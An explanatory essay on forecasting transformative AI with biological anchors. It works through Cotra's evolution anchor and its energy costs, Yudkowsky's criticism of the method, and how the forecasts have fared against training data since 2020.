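Some evidence of how hard intelligence is to evolve comes from abilities that evolved outside the human line. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved memory and tool use separately, and so have crows and elephants. Humans could have existed without this happening, so these abilities are probably not extraordinarily hard to evolve once nervous systems exist. But the shared ancestor already had a nervous system, and the origin of nervous systems could have been a fluke. Octopus brains may also work in a way that evolution could not have extended to human-level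 thought.

The timing of evolution on Earth also suggests that intelligence probably didn't depend on hundreds of very unlikely steps. If intelligence required n such steps in a fixed order, the chance of completing them all within a time t would be proportional to tⁿ. About 80% of the time during which Earth can support life has passed, so with seven steps, only 0.8⁷, or 21%, of the planets where intelligence evolved would have produced it this early. With a hundred steps, the figure would be about two in ten billion. By the same model, at most one such step is likely to have occurred since humans and chimpanzees diverged.

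This argument limits how many improbable steps evolution needed, but not how improbable each one was. A single step with odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would still fit the timing. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence gives perhaps moderate support to the view that intelligence was not exceedingly hard to evolve, which seems about right. The support is strongest for the period after nervous systems appeared, which is the part of evolution a programmer would most need to repeat.

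### Cotra's evolution anchor

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used a similar estimate in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) to forecast when AI might transform the economy. She compared the compute needed to train such an AI with several quantities from biology, which she called anchors. The largest is all the computation in animal brains since neurons first evolved.

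Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a small worm. Around 10²¹ nematodes are alive at any time, and she supposed that the nervous system of each performs about 10,000 FLOP/s, which gives 10²⁵ FLOP/s for the whole population. Nervous systems have existed for roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, so the total is

10²⁵ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Shulman and Bostrom's least computationally demanding model of neurons gives nearly the same total. Running at 10³⁴ FLOP/s for a year, or about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, takes about 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP. In 2023 Ahuja and Schmidt re-estimated Cotra's anchor at 1.8 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, a difference that fivefold annual growth would cover in about a year.

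Cotra did not expect anyone to need as much as 10⁴¹ FLOP. She put the chance that this amount or less would be enough, with the methods of 2020, at about 90%, which is why Epoch AI describes the anchor as a soft upper bound. Cotra cited AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that learned to play the video game StarCraft II, as evidence that engineers could do better than evolution. Training it took about 10²³ FLOP, less than the brains of evolving animals together performed in a single second. If training were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals.

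The bound leaves out a potentially large amount of computation. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that a programmer would have to simulate the animals' environment as well as their brains. Evolution already had a physical world to work in. Cotra's 90% explicitly assumed that researchers would have suitable environments, so Sempere's objection doesn't contradict it, but it does mean that 10⁴¹ FLOP is not an upper limit on the computation needed for the whole project. Shulman and Bostrom thought abstract tests of reasoning would probably work better than a faithful copy of nature. They dismissed testing simulated minds in real robots because evolution at the speed of the physical world might take millions of years.

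### Two dates and one energy bill

The largest known training run, Grok 4's in mid-2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Reaching 10⁴¹ FLOP would take 2 × 10¹⁴ times as much compute, or about 47.5 doublings. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest run will reach that level in 20.5 years, around the end of 2045. If it grows 1.4-fold a year, as it might if only chips improved and spending stayed constant, that will take 98 years, until about 2123.

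Both dates hold only if somebody can power the computer. Today's AI chips perform about 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, so the run would take 10²⁹ joules. The world uses roughly 6 × 10²⁰ joules of energy a year from all sources, so the run would use as much energy as the world does in about 170 million years at the present rate.

Better chips can't reduce the energy needed by enough. At the estimated ceiling for conventional chips, about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ such operations per joule, the run would still take 3.4 × 10²⁶ joules, or about 570,000 years of world energy use. The ceiling is uncertain by a factor of five, which is too little to change the conclusion. If 4-bit arithmetic were precise enough, the energy needed would drop to about 35,000 years of world use.

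Energy limits rule out both dates. On the faster path, compute grows fivefold a year while chips become about 1.4 times as efficient, so the energy needed for the largest run grows about 3.6-fold a year. By about 2036, nine years before the target, a single run would use as much energy as the whole world does now. The slower path runs into the same limit. Chips reach their maximum efficiency after a few decades at most, and the rest of the increase in compute has to come from using more energy. To complete the run within a year by 2123, world energy use would have to double about every five years for a century, and the run would then use all of it. The computers would release about 60 times as much heat as the Earth receives from the Sun.

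A reversible computer might avoid this limit, but nobody has built one near this scale. Otherwise, a programmer has to find a search that needs less computation. If the search needed five orders of magnitude less, the run would still use as much energy on perfect chips as the world uses in nearly six years. If it needed ten orders less, the run would take 10³¹ FLOP and could draw about one gigawatt for a year, well within the capacity of a large power station. Shulman and Bostrom considered both reductions possible.

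### Estimates from a single brain

Estimating the computation one brain performs gives a far smaller number than estimating the computation needed to evolve it. In 1998, Moravec compared the retina with robot vision programs and calculated that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to match it. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Kurzweil's figure was 2 × 10¹⁶, and Cotra's central estimate is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. These estimates differ by up to a factor of 200, which is small compared with the uncertainty about how much computation evolution would require.

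A single H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, which matches Cotra's estimate for the human brain. The chip would still need a suitable program to produce a human-level mind, and these figures leave out the computation required to find one, which for evolution was 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Cotra also considered the computation a brain performs while a person grows up and learns. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for about 32 years, or a billion seconds, a brain performs 10²⁴ FLOP. Grok 4's training took 500 times as much. Cotra doubted that machines could learn as efficiently as children, who are born with whatever evolution has built in. GPT-3, for example, trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of reading. She therefore multiplied the figure by about a thousand, then raised it again because companies could already afford the cheaper runs and had produced no such AI.

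Cotra gave most weight to estimates that assume a brain-sized neural network and extrapolate from existing networks how much data it would need. These assume a model that performs 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of experience and has about 3 × 10¹⁴ adjustable parameters. They differ in how long the model must wait to learn whether its actions worked. Training takes about 10³¹ FLOP if the wait is half a minute and about 10³⁸ FLOP if it is a year. Another estimate assumes that researchers could specify the network with only as many parameters as the genome has bytes.

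The table adds waiting times from Grok 4's level and the energy each run would need on chips at the efficiency ceiling.

| Cotra's anchor | Median FLOP | Wait at fivefold growth | Wait at 1.4-fold growth | Equivalent world energy use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 2 years | 9 years | 2 seconds |
| Brain-sized network, half-minute lessons | 10³¹ | 6 years | 29 years | Half an hour |
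| Network as compact as the genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10 years | 46 years | 6 days |
| Brain-sized network, nine-hour lessons | 3 × 10³⁴ | 11 years | 53 years | 2 months |
| Brain-sized network, one-year lessons | 10³⁸ | 16 years | 77 years | 570 years |
| All of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 20 years | 98 years | 570,000 years |

Exponential growth makes the anchors look closer together than they are. At fivefold growth a year, the smallest and largest are less than 19 years apart, but the largest needs ten trillion times as much energy as the smallest. With the methods of 2020, the last two rows are out of reach for conventional chips at any growth rate. The rows above them are within reach, but only on the assumption that gradient descent or something like it can find a suitable program in a network of the right size. Cotra thought this likely because the same technique had already produced many useful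 abilities, but she had no proof.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Cotra combined the anchors into one forecast, which gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), arguing that brains and computers use their resources too differently for one to predict the other. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He saw no better reason to expect it when computers match the brain's operations per second, or the total number of operations evolution used.

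In Yudkowsky's account, when artificial general intelligence arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need given that knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first. Because knowledge is rarely lost, the computing power needed should fall over time, so any estimate based on the crudest known method will predictably be too high. Yudkowsky recalled that in about 2006 he dismissed a figure of around 10⁴³ operations for evolution for this reason, although he did not know which better method would come along.

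He also attacked Cotra's assumption that better algorithms halve the compute required every two to three years. If that were all better algorithms did, he argued, a programmer with only the techniques of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo with 8 to 16 times its computing power, which few people who remember the Go programs of 2006 would believe. This is a fair criticism of assuming that better algorithms reduce compute by a fixed factor. Gundlach's group later found that the transformer's advantage over older designs increases with scale, so no single factor describes it.

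The comparison with 20 watts is less convincing, because electric power has little to do with how hard a problem is, while computation has a good deal to do with it, as the records of chess programs and language models show. In Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, accepted most of the criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for setting bounds. An estimate that is predictably too high can serve as an upper bound. Yudkowsky and Cotra hardly disagree about using evolution this way, though they do disagree about whether the smaller anchors can justify a median date around 2050.

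However, the energy calculation weakens the case for using evolution to estimate the latest date by which AI will arrive. The amount of computation needed to repeat evolution would almost certainly be enough to produce AI, but it gives no such date if nobody can ever run that much.

### What training since 2020 has shown

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026, compares Cotra's assumptions with later data. Her forecasts of spending and chip prices were close. Her largest error was underestimating algorithmic progress. She expected better algorithms to make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the measured rate is about 3 times. Over ten years, her rate would give a 14-fold gain and the measured rate a 59,000-fold one.

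Cotra said she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Her main source was a study of programs that classify photographs, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers couldn't work on that goal directly. But classifying photographs was already fairly easy, and methods had much more room to improve on harder tasks.

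Tom Davidson's later version of the model allowed for AI speeding up its own development and gave a median date of 2043. According to the blog post, John Crox replaced the model's assumed growth rates with Epoch AI's figures, and the date moved to 2030. The choice of anchor also matters less when compute and efficiency together grow 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold, because an anchor that is wrong by a factor of a thousand then shifts the date by about three years instead of more than five.

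This gives some support to both sides. Knowledge of methods threw off the forecast, as one would expect from Yudkowsky's argument. But it has so far seemed to act as a steady multiplier on compute, as Cotra assumed, and Astral Codex Ten reports no sign yet of the radical change of approach that Yudkowsky anticipated. The anchors themselves remain untested, since the updated date of 2030 still relies on them.

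The evolution anchor has been the worst guide to how much compute training needs. At Cotra's estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP/s for evolution, Grok 4's training used as much compute as 50 seconds of evolution. Even a run a hundred times larger would match less than an hour and a half. Yet models can now complete some software tasks that take people days.

This doesn't mean that blind search turned out to need little computation. Language models learn mostly from text written by people, whose brains evolution had already produced and whose knowledge took thousands of years to accumulate. Gradient descent saves a great deal of computation by itself, and the text also saves researchers from having to rediscover what it contains. A program that started from simulated worms would have no such text.
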